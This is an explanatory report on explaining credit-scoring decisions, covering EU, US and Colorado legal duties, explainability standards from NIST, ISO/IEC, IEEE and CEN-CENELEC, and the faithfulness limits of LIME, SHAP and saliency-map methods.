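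The explanation would also differ. The lender might write: "The model gave you 355 points, mainly because of two missed payments. Our loan officer reviewed the score, could have overruled it and decided not to." If the officer had refused the loan because of doubts about the applicant's employer, the letter would have to mention those doubts, which attributing the score to the model's inputs could not reveal. Article 86 does not expressly require a counterfactual or an account of the model's logic.

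The Article 86 right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so a fully automated refusal would normally fall under the GDPR. A separate consumer credit directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, will give borrowers a right to an explanation when a lender uses automated processing to assess them, which should make Article 86 apply less often in consumer lending. The Article 86 remedy is also weaker than the GDPR's. Anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority, which enforces the act nationally, but the authority must consider the complaint in its supervision and does not have to rule on the applicant's loan.

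### Did Article 86 move with the high-risk duties?

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the high-risk duties for systems in Annex III. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were to begin. Legislators justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards, guidance and the national authorities were behind schedule.

| Provision | Earlier date | Current date |
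|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, for Annex III systems such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that provisions without a date of their own still apply from the general starting date of 2 August 2026.

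If a loan applicant relied on Article 86 now, the lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. Article 86 covers "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III, but Article 6, which classifies those systems as high-risk, is among the delayed provisions. The applicant could answer that Annex III identifies credit scoring clearly enough and that legislators would have delayed Article 86 too if they had wanted to.

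The second objection is stronger. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system entered the market before the relevant starting date, the act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. "Operators" includes the organisations that use a system. For credit scoring the date is 2 December 2027, so every scoring model now in use predates it. Read literally, the rule exempts all of them from Article 86 for now, and a model without significant design changes could remain exempt for years.

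This grace period arguably does not cover a lender's explanation to an applicant of how it used a score. The recital on the grace period refers to giving providers time and to selling further units of an existing model without new certification. Those are concerns about products, and a lender needs no certificate to give an explanation. But Article 111 is worded more broadly than the recital, and a court would have to choose between them. Until one does, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request about a fully automated refusal.

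### Specific reasons under US credit law

The American duty is older and simpler than the GDPR's. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a creditor that takes adverse action must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons for the decision or tell the applicant how to request them. This duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, so lenders don't have to determine whether it was "solely" automated, as they do under the GDPR.

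Under Regulation B, a creditor cannot merely write that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet internal standards, so "Your score was 355 and we require 400" would be inadequate. The official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored, even if those factors have no obvious connection to creditworthiness. The letter about debts would also be unlawful under Regulation B.

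In other respects the notice can give very little detail. The commentary advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and a creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the creditor can write "length of employment" without adding that three years was too short. It also doesn't have to provide a counterfactual, offer human review or reveal the weights.

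The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for a refusal based on a score. The creditor can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just pass. Suppose applicants who only just pass have an average income of 38, one missed payment and two years in the job, which gives a score of 402.

| Input | Points compared with all applicants | Points compared with those who only just passed |
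|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −90 | −60 |
| Income | −40 | +8 |
| Years in the job | −10 | +5 |
| Total | −140 | −47 |

The lender would list missed payments and income, and perhaps job tenure, under the first method. Under the second, it would list only missed payments, because the applicant did slightly better than the comparison group on income and job tenure. Both notices would be lawful and would accurately reflect the same formula. The second seems more useful to someone who wants to know what prevented approval, although the applicant would not learn that a higher income could also have led to approval.

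An applicant who doesn't receive proper reasons can sue for actual damages and for punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case. The court can also order the creditor to comply, but the applicant has no general right to a new decision on the loan.

### What remains of the federal guidance on algorithms

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In May 2022 it stated that a creditor may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that creditors who use post hoc explanations must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models. LIME's poor results in FinRegLab's tests show why validation is needed.

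In September 2023 the bureau addressed the checklist of reasons in its sample forms. A creditor that ticks the nearest box breaks the rule if the box doesn't describe the real reason. For example, if a lender refuses a loan because of the applicant's income and its formula ignores the amount requested, it should write "level of income" rather than tick "income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

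Both circulars have less legal force than the law they interpret. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 as part of a general move away from regulating through guidance, so anyone citing either circular should first confirm its status. Withdrawing a circular would not change the lender's duty, because the act and Regulation B require specific reasons with no exception for algorithms, and the commentary requires those reasons to be accurate. A lender could dispute the bureau's warning about post hoc methods, but it would still have to defend the accuracy of its notice.

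### Colorado's unsettled law

Colorado went further than federal law when it passed a broad AI act in 2024. The act covers "consequential" decisions, on matters such as lending, jobs and housing, in which a high-risk AI system is a substantial factor. Besides the principal reasons for the decision, the organisation must state how and to what degree the system contributed, what type of data it processed and where the data came from. The consumer can correct wrong data and appeal the decision, with human review where technically feasible. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and banks can satisfy it through equivalent federal or state supervision.

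Colorado legislators first set the duties to begin on 1 February 2026. In August 2025, after failing to agree on amendments, they postponed the start to 30 June 2026, which left another session in which to rewrite the act. The act's 2024 terms may therefore not match what the state requires now, and a lender should check for later amendments before relying on them.

Under those terms, the refused applicant would get more practical help than the federal notice offers. The applicant would learn that two missed payments and a modest income were the main reasons, that the score determined the outcome, and that the payment record came from a credit bureau. The letter would also explain how to correct the record and appeal to a person.

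## What do technical standards on explainability ask for?

Laws such as the AI Act leave much of the engineering detail to technical standards. A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out an agreed way of doing something. For example, an ISO/IEC standard fixes the size of a bank card at about 85.6 by 54 millimetres, so that any bank's card fits any cash machine. Nobody has an instrument that can check an explanation the way a ruler can check a card, and most documents on explainability describe good practice without setting a pass mark.

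### Who writes standards, and when they bind

Committees of experts write most standards. National bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany, take part in ISO/IEC's committees and vote on the drafts. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, work similarly, and their joint committee JTC 21 is drafting the standards for the AI Act. Volunteer working groups draft the standards at IEEE, an international association of engineers. NIST is a government agency, and its AI publications are guidance.

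Committee membership matters when a standard may determine what counts as complying with the law. According to the European Ombudsman, a complainant preparing a report on AI standardisation asked the European Commission in January 2025 about the openness of CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21.

Standards use a few verbs in fixed senses. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. If a standard read "the letter shall name the factors that lowered the score", a lender that left them out could not claim to conform, but it could if the standard used "should" instead.

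Standards are voluntary unless something else makes them binding, such as a bank's contract with its software vendor. A legislature can also reward compliance. Colorado's 2024 AI act, as passed, gave a company a defence if it found and corrected its own violation and also followed NIST's risk framework or a comparable one.

The EU has a more formal route, in which the Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard and, if it accepts the result, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows the cited standard is then presumed to conform with the legal requirements the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard on quality management, illustrates this presumption. A regulator who disagrees has to show what is wrong with the product. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show compliance another way.

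International standards don't get this presumption automatically. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) recognises ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union as international standardisation bodies, but not IEEE. Even an ISO/IEC document needs European adoption and a citation in the Official Journal before it creates the presumption.

### NIST's four principles

NIST's best-known document on explainability is IR 8312, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), which proposes principles for systems that are intended or required to be explainable. It is a report, so companies cannot conform to it as they would to a standard. NIST presented the draft as a way to "stimulate a conversation" about what people should expect of decision-making machines.

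The Explanation principle requires a system to give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. It sets no standard of quality, so the reasons may be wrong, uninformative or unintelligible. For example, a refusal whose only explanation is "reason code 7" could arguably meet the principle.

The Meaningful principle requires that the intended recipient understand the explanation. The kind of explanation that works for a person changes as they gain experience. Researchers can test understanding with prediction tasks like those in DARPA's programme, or by asking people how the output would change if the input did. Phillips and colleagues cite an experiment in which people predicted a model's behaviour better when they saw less of its workings, perhaps because seeing more overloaded them. Disclosing more may therefore make an explanation less meaningful.

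Explanation Accuracy, also called faithfulness, requires an explanation to correctly reflect the system's actual reasons or process. It is separate from the accuracy of the decision. If the refused applicant would have repaid the loan, the lender's decision was wrong, but "two missed payments" would still be an accurate explanation of how the lender reached it.

Three possible letters to the applicant show how these principles come apart.

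| Letter | Explanation | Meaningful | Explanation Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We refused you because of your existing debts" | Met | Met | Not met, since the formula has no debt term |
| The formula and the applicant's inputs, with no comment | Met | Probably not met for most applicants | Met |
| "Two missed payments and a modest income lowered your score most" | Met | Met | Met |

A lender could send the letter about debts to every refused applicant and satisfy two of the principles each time. It would probably get fewer questions than a lender that sent the formula.

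Phillips and colleagues accept that making an explanation accurate can conflict with making it meaningful. Their example is the US weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which gives a reason to take shelter but not the reason forecasters issued the warning. By some measures that is a poor explanation, but a longer one might lead to deaths. They therefore leave the choice of accuracy metric open.

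That flexibility is reasonable in the tornado example, but it gives a lender a lot of freedom. Suppose the lender counts a letter as accurate if every factor it names lowered the score. A letter that names only short job tenure would pass, although tenure accounts for 10 of the 140 points (7 per cent) between the applicant's score and the average. If the lender required the named factors to cover at least 80 per cent of the gap, that letter would fail, and one naming missed payments and income would pass with 93 per cent. IR 8312 does not require the lender to use the stricter rule.

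The Knowledge Limits principle is that a system should operate only under the conditions its developers designed it for, and only when its confidence level is high enough. A bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry to identify the species, the classifier should report that the picture is too blurry instead of guessing.

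The lender's formula has no such safeguard. An applicant with an income of 400, twelve missed payments and three years in the job would score 1,195 and get the loan, even if nobody like that appeared in the lender's past records. To meet the principle, the lender could have the software refer any application outside the range of those records to an officer. Phillips and colleagues found little work on how to evaluate knowledge limits, and they don't suggest how confident a system should be.

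They also reviewed psychological research to assess people against the same principles, and concluded that people's explanations of their own judgements are largely unreliable. Most of the ways forensic scientists explain evidence to juries turned out to be misleading or confusing. When a law or standard treats a human reviewer as the remedy for an opaque model, the reviewer's own stated reasons for a refusal may not be accurate either.

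### What the Risk Management Framework adds

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, covers how an organisation runs its AI systems. It groups the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

Explainability appears in several of the framework's recommended outcomes. Under "measure", the organisation explains, validates and documents the model and interprets its output in context. Under "map", it documents the system's knowledge limits and how people will use and oversee the output. The framework also suggests reducing the risks of an unexplained system by describing how the system works in terms that suit each reader's role and skill.

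These outcomes describe work for someone in the organisation to do, whereas IR 8312 describes only the qualities of a good explanation. A lender that followed the framework might put one manager in charge of refusal letters, check 200 of them against the model each month, record the errors, and decide in advance how many errors would lead it to withdraw the model.

The framework doesn't specify the number 200 or the acceptable number of errors, because each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk. Organisations following it should also document any characteristics they cannot or will not measure. This encourages honesty, but a lender could write "we did not measure explanation accuracy" in its records and reasonably claim to have followed that part of the framework.

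### ISO/IEC's technical specification

In September 2025, ISO/IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification on the explainability and interpretability of machine learning models and AI systems. A technical specification is a step below a full international standard, and ISO uses the form for subjects that are still developing. According to its official abstract, TS 6254 describes methods for meeting the explainability objectives of different groups, including industry, policymakers and end users, and gives guidance on which methods suit which objectives at each stage of a system's life.

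The free preview contains the definitions and part of the chapter on what different groups need. ISO/IEC kept the draft's broad definition of an explanation, so a justification the system never used still counts as one.

In a passage on end users, ISO/IEC says that several paths often lead from an input to an output, and that an explanation can select the aspects the user controls. Such an explanation can "optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness to the inner-workings of the ...". The word "can" states a possibility, so this sentence neither requires nor recommends the trade-off.

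On a harmless reading of the wording in TS 6254, the lender could tell the applicant that an income of 51.25 would have been enough and leave out the missed payments, because nobody can undo those. That explanation would be true, though incomplete. But the wording also seems to allow an easily understood explanation that misdescribes the model, which would not meet the EU court's demand for the principles "actually applied". A firm that uses TS 6254 to prepare its GDPR explanations should keep to the harmless reading.

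The specification also defines "behavioural accuracy", which is how closely the decisions people would expect from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. Suppose a simple rule about debts matches the lender's decisions for 90 of 100 applicants, because people with large debts often miss payments. As an explanation, the rule would have high behavioural accuracy even though the lender's formula ignores debts. High behavioural accuracy shows that an explanation helps people predict the system's decisions, but it can't establish why the system refused anyone.

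The contents list includes a step for evaluating a system's explanation component, separate from using explanations to evaluate the model. This division is sensible because a lender can test its scoring model thoroughly and never test the software that writes the letters. An annex covers concerns and limitations, which ISO/IEC divided in the March 2025 draft into topics such as confirmation bias, over-interpretation, excessively persuasive explanations and information overload. The annex is "informative", which in ISO's usage means it contains no requirements.

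### IEEE's levels of transparency

IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, was the earliest of these documents to divide transparency into grades. IEEE approved it in December 2021 and published it in March 2022. It covers physical machines, such as self-driving cars and care robots, as well as software that recommends medical diagnoses or answers questions.

The standard defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5, with separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal disputes. Alan Winfield, who chaired the working group, and his colleagues described the levels for users in 2021, when the standard was still a draft.

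| Level | What the user gets | What it might mean for the loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documentation with example situations | A manual with sample refusals |
| 2 | Interactive training material | Practice on invented applications |
| 3 | A brief explanation of the system's latest action, on request | "Missed payments lowered this score most" |
| 4 | A brief account of what the system would do in a given situation, on request | "With one missed payment, the score would be 415" |
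| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the context | A running commentary with less detail for experienced officers |

An assessor can check most of this fairly easily, because a system either answers "what would you do if?" questions or doesn't. The standard leaves it to a buyer, a regulator or the developer to choose the level a product needs, so a bank could specify in a contract that its officers need level 4.

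The levels measure how much a user can find out and in what form, so a system at level 5 could give a fluent commentary that is less faithful than the brief explanation at level 3. The drafters addressed this by defining transparency to require that the information be honest and relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour. That requirement is much harder to check than whether the system has a button for requesting an explanation. Level 4 has an advantage here for a scoring model, because the software can run the model on an altered application and report the result.

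IEEE 2894, published in August 2024, is a guide to an architectural framework for explainable AI. In IEEE's terminology, a standard contains mandatory requirements, while a guide suggests approaches and leaves the choice to the reader. IEEE sells the full text, but the public abstract describes a blueprint for building, deploying and managing machine learning models with a variety of explanation methods. It covers types of method, when each type applies, and how to evaluate performance. A developer could use the guide to decide whether a credit model needs a feature attribution or a counterfactual, but the abstract doesn't mention a minimum result the method must achieve.

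### The European standards in late 2026

According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on subjects including transparency towards users and human oversight. "Users" here means organisations such as the lender. The Commission did not ask for a standard on the explanations owed to affected people under Article 86, so even a complete set of harmonised standards would not give the lender an official model for its letter to the applicant.

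JTC 21 first planned a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight, listed as prEN 18229-1 in *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, a project record from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). By March 2026 it had moved transparency and oversight together into a third part, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026). It has since given each of the three subjects its own part.

The draft standard on logging is furthest ahead. In May 2026, JTC 21 submitted the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), to a public enquiry, in which national bodies comment and vote. Leon Smith stressed in June that it was not final (*Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). The draft on human oversight followed in the summer. BSI issued the British version for comment on 30 July (*BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026), and the German comment period was due to end on 7 October.

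The transparency standard, which matters most for explanations, is less far along than the other two. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in an EU-funded catalogue of standards, numbers it prEN 18229-2, which DIN had listed as the number for accuracy and robustness. It seems that no public enquiry on the transparency standard had opened by early October 2026.

The public contents list of the oversight draft, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), gives some idea of what providers will have to do. It has sections on three kinds of oversight: reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening when an alert sounds, and monitoring continuously. Other sections cover tools that help the overseer interpret outputs, and functions for disregarding, overriding or reversing them. For example, the lender might review refusals monthly, set an alert for scores between 390 and 400,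 and give the loan officer a button to replace the model's decision.

The most interesting heading is "Testing for automation bias". A provider could, for instance, plant 50 wrong scores among 500 and count how many the officers correct. If they corrected only ten, oversight would be failing even though the override button worked. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a button exists, but how well it is used depends on the people, their training and their workload. The contents list doesn't show whether the draft sets a pass mark for the test.

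None of these drafts will give a presumption of conformity until JTC 21 has dealt with the comments, the national bodies have approved a final text, and the Commission has cited it. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports two measures meant to prevent delays: strict time limits for resolving comments, and a Commission check of each standard's eligibility before the enquiry instead of after it. The duties for credit scoring start on 2 December 2027, about fourteen months away. If the standards were late, providers would still have to meet those duties, but they would have to work out for themselves how to comply. Some national authorities have published their own guidance in the meantime. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, issued its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) and intends to update it as the standards develop.

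### The documents side by side

| Document | Audience served | Must an explanation be faithful? | Test or numerical threshold | Can anyone certify conformity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST IR 8312 (2021) | Anyone who receives an explanation | Yes, as a principle | No fixed metric or threshold | No |
| NIST Risk Management Framework (2023) | Organisations that build or use AI | It calls for validation but sets no rule on faithfulness | The organisation chooses | No official certificate |
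| ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) | Developers, users, auditors, regulators and people affected | No, since a justification can be enough | Covers evaluation; no threshold in the public text | Unlikely, since it mainly offers guidance |
| IEEE 7001 (2022) | Users, the public, certifiers, investigators and legal experts | Information must be honest and relevant to causes | Levels 0 to 5; no numerical score for faithfulness | An assessor can check the levels |
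| IEEE 2894 (2024) | Developers and operators of explainable systems | The abstract doesn't specify | Covers evaluation; the abstract names no threshold | Unlikely, since it is a guide |
| prEN 18229-2, transparency (draft) | Providers, for the benefit of organisations that use AI | Undecided until a final text exists | Undecided | Not yet |
| prEN 18229-3, human oversight (draft) | Providers and the people who oversee systems | The contents list doesn't specify | A test for automation bias; no threshold in the contents list | Not yet |

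### What a firm could claim

A lender that worked through the NIST documents could truthfully say it had followed NIST's guidance and show its records to a regulator or customer. It could not say that NIST had approved its model. If it used TS 6254, it could also say it had chosen its explanation method by a recognised procedure.

IEEE 7001 supports a more specific claim, such as "this system meets level 4 for users". The lender should also say who carried out the assessment, because a vendor's assessment of its own system is weaker evidence than an outsider's. It should name the group the level applies to, since a system can reach level 4 for loan officers while giving applicants no explanation.

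Once the Commission cites the European standards, the provider of a credit model could claim a presumption of conformity with the parts of Articles 13 and 14 that the standards cover. The AI Act lets providers of credit-scoring models assess their own conformity, so this claim would not normally mean that an outside body had examined the model. Before the Commission cites the standards, "built to the draft European standard" describes engineering practice and carries no presumption of conformity.

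The lender could not rely on any of these documents to claim that its explanations are faithful, that its officers catch the model's mistakes, or that a particular refusal letter is lawful. To claim that its explanations are faithful, it would need its own test results. For example, it could repeat one of FinRegLab's tests on 1,000 of its own refusals and report that changing the inputs named in the letters reversed 920 of them, along with how many were reversed by changing randomly chosen inputs. A customer could then ask about the other 80 and compare the results with another lender's.

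## Do explanation methods report what the model actually did?

A lender that wants to call its explanations faithful has to test them against its own model, and the result depends heavily on the explanation method. LIME and SHAP run the model many times on altered inputs and condense the outputs into a short list of numbers. This list can be correct and still mislead someone who takes it as the answer to a different question.

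### How LIME fits a simple formula

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME to explain any classifier without looking inside it. LIME lists the parts of the input, such as the words of a text or the patches of a picture, and makes perhaps 5,000 copies with parts removed at random. It then runs the model on the copies and fits a short linear formula to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original.

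In symbols, LIME looks for the simple formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the model's output for it, and z′ is the same copy written as a list of which parts are present and which are absent. The sum Σ runs over all the copies. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues used it to rule out formulas with more than a fixed number of words or patches.

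The choice of σ can change the explanation greatly. In the altered version of the lender's formula, each missed payment subtracts 90 points for incomes below 45 and 60 points for incomes of 45 or more. For an applicant with an income of 44 and two missed payments, comparing copies with incomes of 43.5 and 44.5 suggests that each additional thousand of income adds 4 points. Comparing copies at 43 and 45 suggests 34 points, because the smaller penalty applies at 45, and comparing copies at 34 and 54 suggests 7. Each figure is correct for its own range. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) points out that LIME's weights are heuristic choices, so the method itself gives no reason to prefer one range.

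The random copies add some noise. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to it, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A lender could run LIME several times on the same refusal to see whether the reasons stay the same. It could also report how well the simple formula fits the copies, which Ribeiro and colleagues suggest for models that are strongly non-linear even close to the case in question. Even a formula that fits well cannot explain a decision if its terms cannot describe what the model relied on. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of image patches can explain why, because the colour is in all of them.

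LIME's best results come from finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94 per cent of unseen posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, nearly all of them about atheism. Even if LIME's weights are only roughly right, a clue like this is useful to a developer, who can check it against the data, whereas a refused applicant can't check a reason this way.

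### How SHAP divides the credit

Lundberg and Lee based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between this applicant's output and the average output. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the share of the credit or blame that input i receives.
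- n is the number of inputs.
- S is a set of inputs that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. The sum Σ runs over every such set, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the output to expect when only the inputs in S are known.
- v(S ∪ {i}) is the output to expect when i is known as well.
- The mark "!" means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.

The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The formula therefore gives the average change in the expected output when i is revealed, taken over every order of revealing the inputs one by one. For the refused applicant under the altered loan formula, lowering the income took off 55 points in one order and 100 in the other, so income's share is the average, −77.5. Missed payments get −112.5 and tenure −10, and the three shares together account for the gap of 200 points.

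Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain an output by adding up shares, only Shapley values have three properties at once. The shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, a missing input gets a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input has at least as much effect as before. This is an advantage over LIME, whose usual settings do not guarantee all three. But the proof takes as given v(S), the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. Most models can't run with an input missing, so someone has to choose what to substitute for it.

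The calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs can form more than a million sets, so SHAP software usually estimates the shares from a sample of sets or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

### Half the credit for an input the model never reads

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) criticises SHAP's original definition using a small example where the choice of v(S) matters. A model has two inputs, x1 and x2, but it outputs x1 and ignores x2. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, as if two credit bureaus reported the same fact, and they are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The applicant has both inputs at 1, so the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average. SHAP has to divide this difference of 0.5 between x1 and x2.

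| Inputs known | Expected output if absent inputs are drawn independently | Expected output if absent inputs are drawn to fit the known ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when x2 alone is known. With independent draws, x1 could still be 0 or 1, so the expected output stays at 0.5. Revealing x2 never changes the expected output, and revealing x1 adds 0.5 in either order, so x1 gets a credit of 0.5 and x2 gets 0.

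With conditional draws, if x2 is 1, then x1 is also 1. Whichever input comes first raises the expected output by 0.5, and the other adds nothing. Each input therefore averages 0.25 over the two orders, so an input that the model never reads receives half the credit.

Independent draws, also called interventional draws, show how the output would change if someone fed the model a different value. Conditional draws show how learning a value changes the output we expect. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional draws but approximated them with independent ones because those are easier to calculate. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with independent draws in the first place.

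Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice between conditional and interventional shares depends on the purpose. They used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional shares identified more of the 40, because genes that vary together shared the credit even when the model had picked only one of them. For loans, they recommend interventional shares, which use independent draws. They tested this on data from an online lender by replacing each applicant's highest-ranked inputs with average values, and the predicted risk fell much further when interventional shares set the ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because their model was linear on the scale they measured, and on that scale an input's interventional share equals the change caused by replacing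 it with its average.

The law provides a stronger argument than the experiment for using independent draws in a refusal letter. US credit rules and the EU court's 2025 ruling both require lenders to give the reasons they actually used, so a letter that named x2 would satisfy neither. Conditional shares are better for an auditor who suspects that a model has reconstructed a forbidden input, such as race, from other inputs.

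*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that conditional draws require an additional model of how the inputs depend on each other, which can also be wrong. Independent draws test the original model on cases unlike any in the data, such as an applicant with x1 at 1 and x2 at 0.

Work from 2026 has made the distinction more precise but has not settled the dispute. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls v(S) often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution and lists researchers on both sides. Some who work on risk management prefer conditional draws because independent draws can give closely related inputs implausibly large shares. *Null importance* (2026) finds that even the meaning of a zero share depends entirely on the version of v(S). A bank that reports "SHAP values" without naming the version therefore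 omits information the reader needs.

### Scrambling the model

For pictures, an attribution is usually a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most. These maps often look convincing because they outline the object in the picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned.

One test replaced the weights of trained networks with random values, layer by layer from the output end. Another shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. A faithful saliency map should change substantially in both cases.

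Maps based on the plain gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, changed when the researchers randomised the network. So did maps from a method called GradCAM. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, which produce sharper pictures, gave almost the same maps as before. Their maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a blank picture to the real one, gave a mixed result. The shape of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation, but the signs that mark pixels as evidence for or against the label no longer matched the original map.

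This was important evidence against judging explanations by eye, but the results for individual methods are less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the pictures. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. Passing is also weak evidence that a method is accurate, because a map can depend on the weights and still give the wrong reason. Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement. For example, in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the maps of a new image classifier changed greatly when its designers randomised the weights.

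### When the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled that bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

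The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One dataset concerned COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending. Although there were only seven inputs to rank, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced opposing rankings for some defendants. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For pictures, agreement varied with the level of detail. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods showed practically no agreement on individual pixels, with a correlation of 0.001.

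Two explanation methods can disagree and both be faithful to the model. For the lender's original formula, a gradient gives the weights, so a year in the job (5 points) ranks above a thousand of income (4 points). SHAP gives each input's contribution to the refused applicant's score, and there income (−40) ranks above tenure (−10). But users rarely know which list answers their question. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and practitioners, in 86 per cent of responses people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

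One proposed remedy is to train models so that explanation methods agree more, which *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats as a setting the developer can adjust. If the training makes the model simpler near each case, explanations should also become more accurate. But two methods can agree on a wrong explanation, so agreement is a poor substitute for checking the model. Operators can also deliberately make explanations misleading, which is another reason for outsiders to run their own checks.

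### What a share cannot tell you

People often take a positive share to mean that more of the input would help, and a share near zero as proof that the input doesn't matter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites an example of the second reading, a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on patients' survival.

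Both readings can fail in simple cases. Under the lender's formula, an applicant with the average income of 50 gets an income share of zero, yet another thousand would add 4 points. Suppose the lender gave 5 points for each year in the job up to ten and took 5 away for each year after that. An applicant with twelve years would get 40 points, compared with 25 for the average applicant, so the share would be +15, even though one more year would lower the score.

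Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this is a general problem for methods with two properties. First, the shares assigned to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. Second, an input that doesn't interact with the others gets the same share it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The theorem concerns a user who has only the attribution and must answer a question such as "Would raising this input raise the output?" Sensitivity is how reliably the user says yes when yes is right, and specificity is how reliably the user says no when no is right. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on each, and always saying yes scores 1 and 0. The theorem states that

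specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee a better total than guessing. The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant but have the same attribution. This is possible because the attribution also depends on how the model treats people far from the applicant, and the constructed models differ there by just enough to cancel the difference nearby.

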